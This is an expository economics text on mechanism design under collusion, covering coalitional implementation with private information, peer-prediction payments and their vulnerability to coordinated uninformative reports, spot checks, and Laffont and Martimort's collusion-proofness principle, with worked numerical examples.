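The second rule works like the flags in Korpela's mechanism. This mechanism uses the traders' endowments as the fallback, so unlike Korpela's, it doesn't need an outcome that is terrible for everyone. It also never destroys goods.

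### Why the private core passes

An allocation $x$ is in the *interim private core* if no group can make all its members better off in some state by redistributing its own goods, when each member's share can depend only on what he knows. Formally, there is no state $\omega$, group $S$ and shares $y_i$ that meet this restriction and satisfy both $\sum_{i\in S}y_i=\sum_{i\in S}e_i$ and $V_i(\omega,y_i)>V_i(\omega,x_i)$ for every $i\in S$.

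Suppose a group could gain by a lie that nobody can detect. The outsiders report honestly and their trades depend only on what they know, so the lie leaves them with the same goods as before. The liars could give the outsiders a little of their gain, which would make everyone better off than under $x$. The group of all traders would then have rejected $x$, so $x$ was not in the core. Monotonicity holds for a similar reason. If a deception leads to an allocation outside the core, some group can do better with its own goods, but it could not have improved on the honest core allocation in this way.

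Pooling can undo this protection, as another of Hahn and Yannelis's examples shows. Two farmers each harvest either 10 or nothing, and at least one of them always harvests 10. The three possible outcomes are equally likely. The farmers agree to share the total equally, but a farmer with 10 gains by claiming to have nothing. If the other farmer also has 10, he hands over 5 and the liar ends up with 15. If the other farmer has nothing, the two claims cannot both be true, so no trade takes place and the liar keeps 10 instead of giving up 5.

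A third person who sees both harvests can help. A farmer with a harvest pays 2, one without receives 2, and the third person keeps the 4 left over when both have harvests. Each farmer's trade now depends only on his own harvest, and the third person can expose a false claim. All three would sign this contract before the harvest, but a farmer who already knows he has 10 would refuse to pay. With only one good, the interim private core consists of the original endowments alone, so in this economy the theorem covers only the outcome in which the farmers get no insurance.

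Trade is possible with two goods. In another example, one trader always has 2 more units of the first good than of the second, and the other always has 2 more units of the second than of the first. They can swap one unit of the first good for one unit of the second in every state. Because the swap is always the same, they have nothing to gain by lying about the state.

Hahn and Yannelis report a 1987 finding by Palfrey and Srivastava that neither a related version of the interim core nor the set of all interim efficient allocations can be implemented in Bayesian equilibrium. Both violate the version of monotonicity in which a single trader has to object. According to Hahn and Yannelis, the private core cannot be implemented in Bayesian equilibrium either. It can be implemented under their own concept because a group can sometimes object when no single member could, so coalitions help the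 designer in this case.

Their example does not establish their further claim that a core based on pooled information fails incentive compatibility. In the example, two traders cannot tell two states apart, but a third can. If the two lie together, each one's utility rises from 3.36 to 3.71 in one state. In the other, the third trader's report reveals the lie, all trade is cancelled, and each liar's utility falls from 3.69 to 2.65. Because the states are equally likely, lying lowers their expected utility.

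### When the designer knows neither the beliefs nor the groups

In Hahn and Yannelis's model, the designer knows how likely the traders think each state is. Guo and Yannelis (2020) drop this assumption in *Robust Coalitional Implementation*. Each reporter has a type $\theta_i$, and the designer knows the possible types and the payoffs $u_i(a,\theta)$, but not what reporters believe about each other or which groups can form. The rule $f$ assigns one outcome to each combination of types. Members of a group pool their information before deviating, and each then judges the joint deviation by his own beliefs about the outsiders.

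*Robust coalitional implementation* requires a single mechanism that works whatever the reporters believe. The mechanism must have an equilibrium that yields $f$ and from which no group can profitably deviate, and every Bayesian equilibrium must also yield $f$. This extends double implementation to settings with private information.

The first necessary condition is *robust coalitional incentive compatibility*. For every group $S$, true types $\theta_S$ and false types $\theta'_S$, some member $i$ must satisfy

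$$u_i\big(f(\theta_S,\theta_{-S}),\theta\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(f(\theta'_S,\theta_{-S}),\theta\big)\quad\text{for all }\theta_{-S}.$$

To rule out a joint lie, the same coalition member must fail to gain from it whatever the outsiders' types are. Suppose Ada would gain from a joint lie only if Cleo's pier is sound, and Ben only if it is cracked. They can never both gain, but both will agree to the lie if Ada is sure that the pier is sound and Ben is sure that it is cracked.

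In a variant of one of Guo and Yannelis's examples, two people can gain by misreporting together. Gita and Hugo each value an hour of street lighting at 0, 1/2 or 1. If they report $r_1$ and $r_2$, the town provides $r_1+r_2$ hours and each pays $r_i^2/2$. Reporting honestly is strictly best for each of them, whatever the other reports. If both values are 1/2, honest reports give each of them 1/2 − 1/8 = 0.375. If both report 1 instead, they get two hours and each ends up with 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

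The rule therefore fails the condition, and no mechanism can implement it robustly if the two may collude. Their pact is not self-enforcing, because either could raise his payoff to 0.625 by reporting honestly while the other exaggerates. Guo and Yannelis still count it as a joint deviation, as in strong equilibrium. If the only possible values are 0 and 1, asking the two for their values implements the rule, whatever they believe and whether or not they collude. Someone who values lighting at 0 only loses by exaggerating, and two people who both value it at 1 already get the most the rule can give them.

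The second necessary condition, *robust coalitional monotonicity*, ensures that someone can expose a false consensus. Let $Y_i$ be the set of safe rewards for a whistle-blower $i$. A reward $y$ assigns an outcome to each combination of the others' reports. It is safe if, for every group $S$ containing $i$, whatever its members' true types and whatever the other members report, some $j\in S$ satisfies

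$$u_j\big(f(\theta),\theta\big)\;\ge\;u_j\big(y(\theta'_{S\setminus\{i\}},\theta_{-S}),\theta\big)\quad\text{for all }\theta_{-S}.$$

So when the outsiders are honest, no group can use the reward to make all its members better off. Now suppose the reporters follow a pattern of lies that sometimes produces a wrong outcome. The condition requires that some reporter $i$, for some true type $\theta_i$ and some report $\theta'_i$ that the pattern allows him, can find a safe reward he prefers whatever he believes. For every belief $\psi$ about the others' true types and their reports under the pattern, there must be a $y\in Y_i$ with

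$$\mathbb{E}_\psi\big[u_i(y(\theta'_{-i}),\theta)\big]>\mathbb{E}_\psi\big[u_i(f(\theta'),\theta)\big].$$

This condition is generally stricter than the one Bergemann and Morris found in 2011 for reporters who act alone, because a reward must also be safe against joint deviations by groups. The two conditions coincide when monetary transfers are possible, because the designer can combine the whistle-blower's reward with large fines for everyone else, so that nobody has a reason to join the whistle-blower.

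The *interior coalitional reward property* completes the sufficient conditions but is not necessary. It requires that each reporter have a countable set $\hat Y_i\subseteq Y_i$ such that, whatever his type and beliefs, he strictly prefers some reward in the set to another. Any lottery over $\hat Y_i$ and one further safe reward must also be safe. The property is usually easy to satisfy if the designer can take things away from people.

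Under these three conditions, the following mechanism works. Everyone reports a type, chooses whether to blow the whistle, and names a safe reward and a positive whole number $k$. If nobody blows the whistle, the reported types determine the outcome. Otherwise, only the first whistle-blower in a fixed order counts. He gets the reward he named with probability $k/(k+1)$, and otherwise the designer draws one at random from $\hat Y_i$. He can always do better by naming a better reward or a higher number, so no equilibrium involves whistle-blowing. A false consensus is not an equilibrium either, because someone would gain by blowing the whistle. Bergemann and Morris's mechanism gives every whistle-blower some chance of an outcome he chooses freely, which a group could exploit.

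### When the designer knows which groups can form

If the designer knows the list $\mathcal{S}$ of possible groups, she needs incentive compatibility only for groups on the list. A group on the list can also jointly object to a false consensus, using rewards that are safe against any larger group on the list. Each member must gain from objecting, whatever he believes about the outsiders, but what members believed about one another no longer matters.

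Guo and Yannelis give an example in which this makes a rule implementable. Suppose Gita and Hugo each know whether their own street is dangerous. The value of an hour of lighting to each of them equals the number of dangerous streets, which is 0, 1 or 2. The town can provide no lighting, two hours at a cost of 1 per person, or four hours at a cost of 4 per person. It wants to choose what is best for both of them, which is no lighting if neither street is dangerous, two hours if one is and four if both are.

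Suppose Gita and Hugo are each almost certain that exactly one street is dangerous, whatever they know about their own. Gita always reports that her street is safe, and Hugo always reports that his is dangerous, so they always get two hours. Since Hugo's report doesn't depend on whether his street is dangerous, Gita cannot do better than two hours by changing her report, and the same is true of Hugo. This also holds in any more elaborate mechanism that implements the rule, because Gita can always send the message she would send if her street were safe, and Hugo the message he would send if his were dangerous. If both streets happen to be dangerous, each gets 3 from two hours instead of the 4 they would get from four hours.

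If Gita and Hugo both switch to reporting honestly, they get their favourite outcome in every state. Gita cannot do this alone, because she cannot make Hugo's report informative. If the town knows that the two can coordinate, it only needs to ask about their streets.

| Rule | Only individuals can deviate | Both can also deviate together | Designer does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate values of 0, 1/2 or 1 | implementable | not implementable | not implementable |
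| Separate values of 0 or 1 | implementable | implementable | implementable |
| Shared value depending on both streets | not implementable | implementable | not implementable |

Under complete information, Maskin monotonicity is necessary whichever groups can form. With private information, individual robust monotonicity is not necessary when the designer can count on people to coordinate. In the lighting example, no single person's preferences and beliefs give him a reason to object, but two people gain by starting to tell the truth at the same time.

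## Payments that compare one report with another

One reporter's private information is often evidence of what another knows. Two inspectors who test the same weld with imperfect instruments will usually, but not always, get the same result. A designer can use this correlation to check one report against another, even if she never learns whether the weld is good. This check catches a single liar, but two liars who coordinate their reports can pass it.

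### A bet on the other person's report

A town sells fishing licences to two boat owners. A licence is worth either 10 or 6 to each owner, with equal probability, and the two owners' values are the same 80% of the time. If the town charged each owner what he says a licence is worth, both would say 6.

The town therefore attaches a bet to each report. An owner wins 2 if the other reports the same value as he does and loses 8 otherwise. If both are honest, the bet is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0 on average. An owner who lies while the other is honest matches 20% of the time, so he expects to lose 6. Claiming 6 when the licence is worth 10 saves him 4 on the price and costs him 6 on the bet, so honesty is an equilibrium. On average, the town collects everything the licences are worth.

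Guo credits the general result to Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean (1988). A seller can be sure of obtaining the buyers' whole gain in a Bayesian equilibrium exactly when each buyer's beliefs satisfy *convex independence*. This means that a buyer's beliefs about the others when he has one value are never a weighted average of his beliefs when he has other values. If they were, any bet that loses money on average for liars with those other values would also lose money on average for the honest buyer.

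With two possible values, the condition requires only that the two beliefs differ, so any correlation is enough. But weak correlation requires large bets. If the owners' values agreed only 51% of the time, the town would have to let them win 147 or lose 153 to make a lie cost 6 on average. Even in the original example, an honest owner pays 18 for a licence worth 10, or 14 for one worth 6, one time in five.

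The bets also reward a joint lie. If both owners always report 6, each wins his bet every time and pays only 4. An owner who values the licence at 10 gains 6, and one who values it at 6 gains 2. Neither can do better by telling the truth while the other keeps reporting 6, because he would then lose his bet. The joint lie is therefore a second equilibrium, and both owners prefer it to honesty.

Guo (2024), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for full surplus extraction*, asks when a seller can obtain the whole gain while preventing any group from affecting her revenue. For almost every distribution of the buyers' information, there are payoffs for which no standard mechanism achieves this.

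### Rewarding agreement

Sometimes the designer has nothing to sell and only wants the information. *Peer prediction* pays reporters according to how their reports compare with those of others. Suppose two inspectors each examine many welds and report each one as "good" or "bad". Each inspector finds half of the welds good, and their findings agree 80% of the time. The authority pays each inspector 1 whenever their reports match, and the inspectors don't care what it does with the reports.

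If one inspector is honest, the other earns 0.8 by being honest too, 0.5 by always saying "good" and 0.2 by always lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. But if both always say "good", each earns 1 without having to look at a weld.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, study tasks such as labelling images and grading other students' work, where accuracy depends on effort that the designer cannot observe. Their remedy for constant reports is to subtract a penalty for agreement across different tasks. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give a general version of the payment. For task $j$, reporter $i$ receives

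$$\mathbb{1}[r_{ij}=r_{kj}]-\sum_{s}F_i(s)\,F_k(s),$$

where the first term is 1 if his report matches reporter $k$'s and 0 otherwise. $F_i(s)$ is the share of reports $s$ that $i$ gives on tasks that $k$ did not do, and $F_k(s)$ is the share that $k$ gives on tasks that $i$ did not do. The penalty is therefore the rate at which their reports would match if they came from unrelated tasks.

| What both inspectors do | Matches on the same weld | Matches across different welds | Payment |
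|---|---|---|---|
| report honestly | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| swap "good" and "bad" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| report an irrelevant cue | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The penalty makes constant reports worthless. Swapping the labels pays as much as honest reporting, because the formula uses only the pattern of agreement, not what the labels mean. A few welds of known quality would expose the swap.

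The last row shows a more serious problem. Suppose the inspectors say "good" if a weld's serial number is odd and "bad" if it is even. Half of the numbers are odd, and both inspectors can read them without error, so they always agree on the same weld but only half the time across different welds. Each earns 0.5 instead of 0.3. Neither gains by being the only one to switch to honest reports, because his reports would then match the other's on the same weld only half the time, and the penalty for matching across different welds would cancel what he earned.

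Reporting a cue that splits the welds evenly pays the inspectors more than honesty if they agree on the cue more than 80% of the time. If both read the cue perfectly, it pays more than honesty when it sorts between about 18% and 82% of the welds into one class. Inspectors who can talk to each other could also toss a coin for each weld and both report the result.

### Why a better formula does not help

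The serial-number trick also works against other payment formulas. Gao and colleagues consider every mechanism that bases payments only on reports, works for any number of reporters from three upwards, and doesn't require the designer to know how the reporters' information is distributed. These include mechanisms that also ask reporters to predict what the others will say. They show that none of these mechanisms can guarantee that every reporter does at least as well in the honest equilibrium as in any other.

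To prove this, take two kinds of information that reporters could truthfully report in equilibrium under the mechanism. Suppose that reporting one kind pays no one less than reporting the other and pays somebody more. If the designer wants the lower-paying kind and the higher-paying kind is an irrelevant cue, then reporting the cue is an equilibrium that pays somebody more than honesty does and no one less. If no such pair exists, reporting the cue always pays at least one person as much as honesty does, so honesty is not better for everyone.

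If collecting the real evidence takes effort and observing the cue doesn't, honesty can leave every reporter worse off. When the cue follows the same statistical pattern as the evidence, reporting the cue brings the same payments as honesty without the effort. This second argument applies even if the designer knows how the evidence is distributed, as long as the reporters can find or create such a cue.

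Paying more doesn't solve the problem. If the authority multiplies all payments by $K$ and examining a weld costs the inspector $c$, an inspector earns $0.3K-c$ by being honest and $0.5K$ by reporting the serial number. A higher $K$ makes it worthwhile to examine a weld when the other inspector is honest, but it also widens the gap between the payoffs in the two equilibria.

Cues of this kind are common. A student grading an essay can see its length and count its grammatical mistakes without following the argument. Gao and colleagues describe mixed experimental evidence on whether people exploit such opportunities. Participants reported truthfully in several studies but colluded on uninformative reports in another.

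### Checking some reports against the truth

The authority can make rewards depend partly on the truth, rather than only on agreement, by examining some welds itself. Suppose it checks a share $q$ of the reports with a method that always finds the truth. A checked report earns 1 if it is right. An unchecked report earns 1 if it matches the other inspector's, with no penalty.

If each inspector is right with probability $a$ and they make mistakes independently, they agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$. Agreement of 80% therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.887. Honest inspectors earn more than a pair who always say "good" if

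$$0.887q+0.8(1-q) > 0.5q+(1-q),$$

which holds once $q$ exceeds about 0.34. If a correct checked report earns 10 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 0.05. A designer can therefore replace many checks with a few that carry high stakes.

These thresholds apply if the inspectors can change their strategy together. The threshold is higher for an inspector acting alone. If his colleague always says "good" and he finds a bad weld, he gains by reporting it only if $q$ exceeds about 0.56, or 0.11 with the higher reward. Between the joint and individual thresholds, constant reports are still a Nash equilibrium, but both inspectors would gain by switching to honesty together, so the authority benefits if they can talk to each other.

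The penalty for matches across welds doesn't reduce the number of checks needed against the serial-number trick. If the authority applies the same penalty to checked reports, a correct finding has an advantage of 0.387 on those reports, while the cue has an advantage of 0.2 on unchecked ones, so the threshold for checks is again 0.34.

Checks do not prevent copying either. If both inspectors report what the first one found, each earns $0.887q+(1-q)$, which is more than they would earn by reporting honestly for any $q$ below 1. Each report is as accurate as before, but the authority gets the same opinion twice and can no longer learn from disagreement between the inspectors.

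### Dropping the comparison

Once the authority checks some reports, it can stop comparing the others. Gao and colleagues study a simpler mechanism that pays a fixed amount for every unchecked report. Each reporter then has nothing to gain from matching anyone, so honesty can be a dominant strategy. If looking at a weld costs $c$, it becomes dominant once the share of checked reports reaches

$$p=\frac{c}{\mathbb{E}[\text{pay for an honest checked report}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{pay for the best effortless one}]}.$$

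In the weld example, the denominator is 0.887 − 0.5 = 0.387. The table shows the share of reports that each mechanism has to check if a report that is checked and correct earns 1.

| What an unchecked report earns | Looking is free | Looking costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if it matches the other report | more than 0.34 | more than 0.51 |
| a fixed amount | any positive share | more than 0.26 |

Comparing reports with each other increases the number of checks the authority needs. If the authority pays inspectors a fixed amount, the reward for being right only has to cover the cost of looking, but if it pays them for agreeing, the reward also has to outweigh what they earn by agreeing without looking.

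Gao and colleagues prove this for any peer-prediction mechanism with an effortless equilibrium that would leave everyone better off than honesty if there were no checks and looking took no effort. They show that every mechanism they knew of that doesn't require knowing the distribution meets this condition if reporters share a balanced cue and the designer rewards checked reports by a formula like Dasgupta and Ghosh's. If reporters also make predictions, the rule for scoring those predictions must be symmetric. Reporters who see a description of each item can easily produce a balanced cue by applying a fixed scrambling rule to the text.

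The proof assumes that checks are costly but rewards are free, which is reasonable for grades or points but not for wages. It also assumes that the chance of a check doesn't depend on the reports. An authority that checks more often when reports are suspiciously uniform might need fewer checks overall. Even when honesty is a dominant strategy, two inspectors can save effort by having one examine the weld and both report what he found.

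Gao and colleagues say that a grading system with fixed pay for unchecked work performed well over three years in a large class. They also describe a hierarchical alternative by Luca de Alfaro and others. Teaching assistants check the top layer of students, whose grades are then used to check the layer below, and so on. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the rewards in the top layer are high enough, but every student has to know which layer they are in.

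### Paying for agreement that is not quite unanimous

Some designers cannot verify any reports. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2014) consider customers who rate a plumber. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their customers and bad ones 15%. The plumber has an 80% chance of being good, so a customer has a 75% chance of being satisfied.

One scheme compares each rating with a single other rating. A matching positive rating earns 1.54, and a matching negative one earns 2.62. If others are honest, a customer earns 1 more on average by being honest than by lying, whatever they experienced. Honest customers earn about 1.40 on average, but they would each earn 1.54 if they all gave positive ratings and 2.62 if they all gave negative ones. No choice of rewards for matching avoids this problem. Honest customers sometimes disagree, so their average is always lower than the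 larger of the two rewards.

Comparing a rating with several others doesn't by itself prevent collusion. The cheapest payments that make honesty an equilibrium reward only unanimous reports. Jurca and Faltings instead reward a rating when exactly one of the others disagrees with it. Even good plumbers disappoint some customers, so honest ratings often include one that differs from the rest. Reporters who simply agree to give the same rating don't earn this reward.

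Payments that support honest reporting and prevent pacts on a single rating require at least four customers. A satisfied customer expects more positive ratings from the others than a dissatisfied one does. Honest reporting therefore requires payments that favour a negative rating when some number $n_1$ of the others are positive, and a positive rating when some larger number $n_2$ are. To prevent pacts on a single rating, $n_1$ must be at least one and $n_2$ must be less than the total number of other customers. Two different numbers can meet these limits only if there are at least three other customers.

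For four customers and the same plumber, their formula gives the following payments, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive amount.

| Own rating | No other rating positive | One positive | Two positive | All three positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | 0 | 12.37 | 0 | $\varepsilon$ |
| positive | $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 6.29 | 0 |

With payments slightly above those in the table, honesty is the only equilibrium in which all customers follow the same fixed strategy. It is not a strong equilibrium, because honest customers earn about 1.82 on average, ignoring $\varepsilon$, while each would earn about 2.55 if all four agreed to report the opposite of what they experienced. They would not keep to this agreement, because a dissatisfied customer would gain slightly by telling the truth.

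Pacts in which people play different roles are harder to prevent. If one customer always gives a positive rating and three always give negative ones, each of the three earns 12.37, and nobody gains by changing his rating alone. Jurca and Faltings prove that no payments can rule out all equilibria of this kind. Their proof starts with just enough customers committed to positive ratings that none of them wants to switch, which the payments for honesty make possible. Others who want to join are added one at a time, until nobody else wants to join or everyone has. Either way, the result is an equilibrium in which the ratings carry no information about the plumber.

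If the customers compare experiences before reporting, no payments can make honesty strictly better than lying. A customer who already knows the other ratings will choose whichever rating pays more, and which one pays more doesn't depend on his own experience.

### How many reporters have to be honest

Jurca and Faltings reduce the damage by paying $\varepsilon$ for unanimous ratings instead of for a rating that contradicts all the others. With four customers, they find only three equilibria: everyone is honest, everyone gives positive ratings, or everyone gives negative ratings. The last two pay almost nothing, so neither is better for everyone than honesty.

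They then argue that if one of the four customers is certain to be honest, only the honest equilibrium remains, even if the other three collude without side payments. This does not follow. Suppose the three colluders always give negative ratings. Each earns 12.37 whenever the honest customer is satisfied, or about 9.28 on average, compared with 1.82 for honesty. None of them gains by giving a positive rating instead, because a positive rating earns nothing when at most one other rating is positive. The honest customer would earn slightly more by also giving a negative rating every time, so the pact is not an equilibrium among four self-interested customers. But if he is honest regardless of what he earns, the three colluders have no reason to abandon it.

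A designer who knows how many customers are honest can try to choose payments that defeat the colluders' particular lies. In their simulations, Jurca and Faltings always found such payments when the colluders all used the same strategy. They conjecture that these payments always exist but do not prove it.

The share of honest reporters needed to deter collusion depends on the payments. In the weld example, suppose there are many inspectors, a share $h$ of them honest, and each earns 1 for matching a randomly chosen colleague. Colluders who always say "good" earn $0.5h+(1-h)$, compared with 0.8 if everyone is honest, so the pact is unprofitable if $h$ exceeds 0.4. With the penalty for matches across welds, the serial-number trick also stops being profitable at 0.4. A single colluder gains by leaving the "good" pact and reporting honestly only if $h$ exceeds 0.625. An honest colleague acts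 as a less accurate spot check, and the designer doesn't have to know which reporters are honest.

### Compensation between pairs

If reporters care about the decision itself, the designer can use this to keep groups honest, even if one person's information doesn't help predict another's. Safronov assumes that people have independent private values and that the designer knows how likely each value is. His mechanism makes every pair of people compensate each other for the effects of their reports.

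The designer puts the people in a fixed order. They report at the same time, but she processes their reports one by one and updates what each person can expect from the efficient decision. When she processes $i$'s report, every other person $j$ pays $i$ the change in $j$'s expected payoff:

$$x_{ij}=\mathbb{E}[u_j\mid \hat\theta_1,\dots,\hat\theta_i]-\mathbb{E}[u_j\mid \hat\theta_1,\dots,\hat\theta_{i-1}].$$

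Here $\hat\theta_i$ is $i$'s report, and the expectation assumes that everyone later in the order will be honest. If the change is negative, $i$ pays $j$.

In Safronov's example, a city can build a park next to two neighbours, Gita and Ida, or next to Hugo, who lives elsewhere. A nearby park is worth 8 or 20 to each person with equal probability, and a distant one is worth nothing. Building near Hugo is efficient only if he values a nearby park at 20 and both neighbours value one at 8. Under the pivotal mechanism, two neighbours with values of 8 can both claim 20 and get the park without paying a tax, as the colluders did with the footbridge.

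Under Safronov's mechanism, the expected payoffs before any reports are 13 for Gita, 2.5 for Hugo and 13 for Ida. If Gita's report of 8 comes first, these become 6, 5 and 12. Hugo therefore pays Gita 2.5, and Gita pays Ida 1. The designer then processes Hugo's and Ida's reports in the same way.

| What the neighbours report when both values are 8 | Their expected total |
|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 15.5 |
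| Gita claims 20 | 13.5 |
| only Ida claims 20 | 13.5 |

When Hugo values the park at 20, their lie takes it away from him, and the three people together get 16 from it instead of 20. This happens half the time, so the expected loss is 2, and the neighbours bear all of it.

Whenever someone else's report changes an honest person's expected payoff, the payments cancel the change. His own report can also change it, but these changes average out to zero over his possible values. His expected payoff before anyone reports is therefore the same whatever the others do. Because the payments add up to zero, a group gets everything left after the honest people outside it receive their expected payoffs, so it does best when the total is as large as possible. The mechanism therefore satisfies coalitional incentive compatibility. Every Bayesian equilibrium is also efficient with probability 1, because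 each person can secure his original expected payoff by being honest.

The guarantee fails if values are correlated, because someone early in the order can use his own value to predict what a later person will honestly report, and choose his report to exploit that prediction. Even with independent values, the guarantee requires that nobody learn another person's report before making his own. Suppose two people choose a temperature between 0 and 1, and each person's loss is the squared distance from his ideal. If the first person's ideal is 0.7 and he learns that the second will report 0.9, his best report is 0.3. The main results also assume that nobody can leave after learning his own value.

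### When payments can deter every group

In the paper presented at the 2020 American Economic Association meeting, Guo asks when a designer can use correlated information to make every efficient decision rule coalitionally incentive compatible, whatever the payoffs, with payments that always add up to zero. This is possible exactly when the information satisfies *strong identifiability*, which Guo also calls coalitional identifiability.

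The condition is equivalent to the existence of suitable payments $\psi_i$. These must add up to zero for every combination of reports, and for every group $S$ that can form, other than the group of all reporters, any false report $\hat\theta_S \neq \theta_S$ must lower the group's expected total:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{E}\big[\psi_i(\hat\theta_S,\theta_{-S})-\psi_i(\theta_S,\theta_{-S})\,\big|\,\theta_S\big]<0.$$

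If such payments exist, the designer can scale them up until they outweigh anything a group could gain from a different decision. The group of all reporters needs no deterrent, because an efficient decision already gives it the highest possible total.

Strong identifiability is a much stronger condition than convex independence. If each reporter has two possible types, convex independence holds whenever his type tells him anything about the others. Strong identifiability fails for every possible distribution if two groups can form that share no members and together include everyone. With three reporters, this happens if any pair can collude, because the third person counts as the other group. With four, it happens if two separate pairs or any group of three can form.

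To see why, suppose one group ignores what it knows and draws its reports at random, with their usual frequencies. Its reports are then unrelated to the other group's. If the other group did this instead, the combined reports would have the same distribution, so the designer couldn't tell which group had lied. To deter both groups, she would have to make both lose on average, which is impossible because whatever one group loses goes to the other.

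The balanced budget causes part of the difficulty. With only two reporters, the condition fails even if they cannot collude. Letting the designer keep or add money would help in that case, as it did for the town selling licences. It doesn't help if all the reporters can collude and care only about the payments, because they would choose whichever reports brought them the largest total payment.

In Guo's example with four reporters, whether suitable payments exist depends on which two pairs of reporters can collude. The first reporter's information determines what every outcome is worth to everyone, and he can gain 5 by lying. If the first and second can collude, and so can the second and third, suitable payments exist for a particular correlated distribution, though some are as large as 524. If the third and fourth can collude instead of the second and third, no payments work.

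Guo also proposes an *ambiguous mechanism*, in which the designer commits to one payment rule but tells the reporters only that it belongs to a certain list. She assumes that reporters judge every plan by its worst result under any rule on the list. In the simplest case, the list contains a payment rule and its exact opposite. Reporters who tell the truth receive zero on average under both rules, while those who lie gain under one and lose under the other. If the losses are large enough, they deter groups as well as individuals. This works only if different information within a group leads to different beliefs about the outsiders, which is true of almost every distribution.

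This result depends heavily on the reporters' pessimism. If they consider the two opposite rules equally likely and care about their average payoff, the payments cancel out whatever they report, so they gain from any lie that improves the decision for them.

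## Collusion as a contract among reporters

Guo's conditions assume that colluders tell each other everything they know. But a colluder's information often affects how much of the joint gain he can claim, so he may prefer to hide it. Whoever writes the side contract then faces the same problem as the designer, which is getting honest answers from people who may profit by lying. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) and *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) study how far a designer can exploit this difficulty.

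### The order of events

In their model, events happen in this order.

1. Each reporter learns his own type, such as his costs or how much he values a project.
2. The designer offers a mechanism. If anyone refuses it, there is no deal and everyone gets zero.
3. A third party, who knows no more than the designer, offers the reporters a side contract. It specifies what they will report and what they will pay each other, depending on what they tell him. If anyone refuses, they all play the mechanism separately.
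4. The reporters send their messages, and the decision and all payments follow.

The third party tries to maximize the reporters' total payoff. He can enforce the side contract but has no money to add. Laffont and Martimort use him as a stand-in for the repeated dealings that sustain real collusion, and his powers set an upper limit on what colluders could achieve by bargaining. He still has to give each reporter a reason to be honest with him and a payoff at least as large as the reporter expects from refusing the side contract. In the main results, the others don't change their beliefs about a reporter who refuses.

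Suppose a road authority wants a bridge repaired, and the repair is worth 12 to it. Two contractors can do the job. Each contractor's cost is 2 or 6 with equal probability, independently of the other's, and only he knows it. If the contractors don't collude, the authority does best to hire the one who reports the lower cost, toss a coin if they report the same cost, and pay the amounts in the second column.

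| Reported costs | Authority pays | Shares under a pact |
|---|---|---|
| both 2 | 2 to the winner | 3 each |
| one 2, one 6 | 4 to the cheaper one | 4 to the cheaper one, 2 to the other |
| both 6 | 6 to the winner | 3 each |

Honesty is a dominant strategy here. The authority pays 4 on average and keeps 8. A contractor with a cost of 2 expects a profit of 1, and one with a cost of 6 expects to break even.

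But the contractors can agree to always report 6, so that the authority always pays 6, and to have the cheaper one do the work. To find out who is cheaper, the third party asks each for his true cost and divides the 6 as in the last column. A cheap contractor then expects a profit of 2 whether he tells the third party the truth or claims a cost of 6. An expensive one expects a profit of 1 and would lose by claiming a cost of 2. The pact raises each type's expected profit by 1, so hidden costs do not by themselves protect the authority.

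### The collusion-proofness principle

The authority could copy this pact into its own contract by always paying 6 and dividing the money as the third party would. The outcome would be the same, but the contractors would have no reason to make a further pact. Laffont and Martimort prove that this always works in their model. A designer can achieve anything that is achievable when reporters collude by using a mechanism under which the reporters gain nothing from any side contract they could agree on.

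The proof combines the original mechanism and the side contract into one new mechanism. If the reporters could improve on the new mechanism with another side contract, the third party could have offered them both side contracts together. This contradicts the assumption that he chose the best side contract available.

This *collusion-proofness principle* lets the designer search for the best mechanism without predicting which side contracts will form. Jeon (2005), in *Failure to Collude in the Presence of Asymmetric Information*, notes that the principle can fail if the third party knows more than the designer or has tools she lacks. Laffont and Martimort also exclude mechanisms that ask reporters about the side contract. The third party could dictate those answers too, the designer could then ask about that, and so on without end.

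The principle guarantees only that some equilibrium has the intended outcome, which is called partial implementation in work on complete information. With weak correlation, Laffont and Martimort's best mechanism also has equilibria in which one reporter always claims a low value and the other is honest. These give the reporters the same total on average but are worse for the designer.

### Fixing the designer's payoff

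The 1997 paper found that collusion does not hurt the designer if the reporters' types are uncorrelated. It considered two reporters with two possible types each, whose contributions are useful only together. Che and Kim extend the result to any number of reporters and types, as long as the reporters are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff.

They rearrange the payments so that the designer's payoff no longer depends on the reports. Each reporter's expected payment stays the same for every report he might make, so he has the same reasons as before to take part and be honest. For two reporters, let $v(\theta)$ be what the decision is worth to the designer, and let $t_i(\theta)$ be the original payment to reporter $i$. Define

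$$T_i(\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[t_i(\theta)-\tfrac12 v(\theta)\,\big|\,\theta_i\big].$$

One version of the new payment is then

$$\hat t_i(\theta)=\tfrac12 v(\theta)+T_i(\theta_i)-T_j(\theta_j)+\mathbb{E}[T_j].$$

The last two terms cancel on average, so reporter $i$ expects the same payment as before. The two payments add up to $v(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[T_1]+\mathbb{E}[T_2]$, so the designer always keeps $-\mathbb{E}[T_1]-\mathbb{E}[T_2]$, the amount she expected to keep under the original mechanism.

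In the contractors' example, $v$ is always 12. Originally, a contractor who reports a cost of 2 expects to receive 2.5, and one who reports 6 expects 1.5, so $T_i(2)=-3.5$, $T_i(6)=-4.5$, and the average is −4. The formula then gives the payments in the third column.

| Reported costs | Average payments before | Payments after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 2 | 1 each | 2 each | 2 | 4 |
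| one 2, one 6 | 4 to the cheaper one, 0 to the other | 3 to the cheaper one, 1 to the other | 4 | 4 |
| both 6 | 3 each | 2 each | 6 | 4 |

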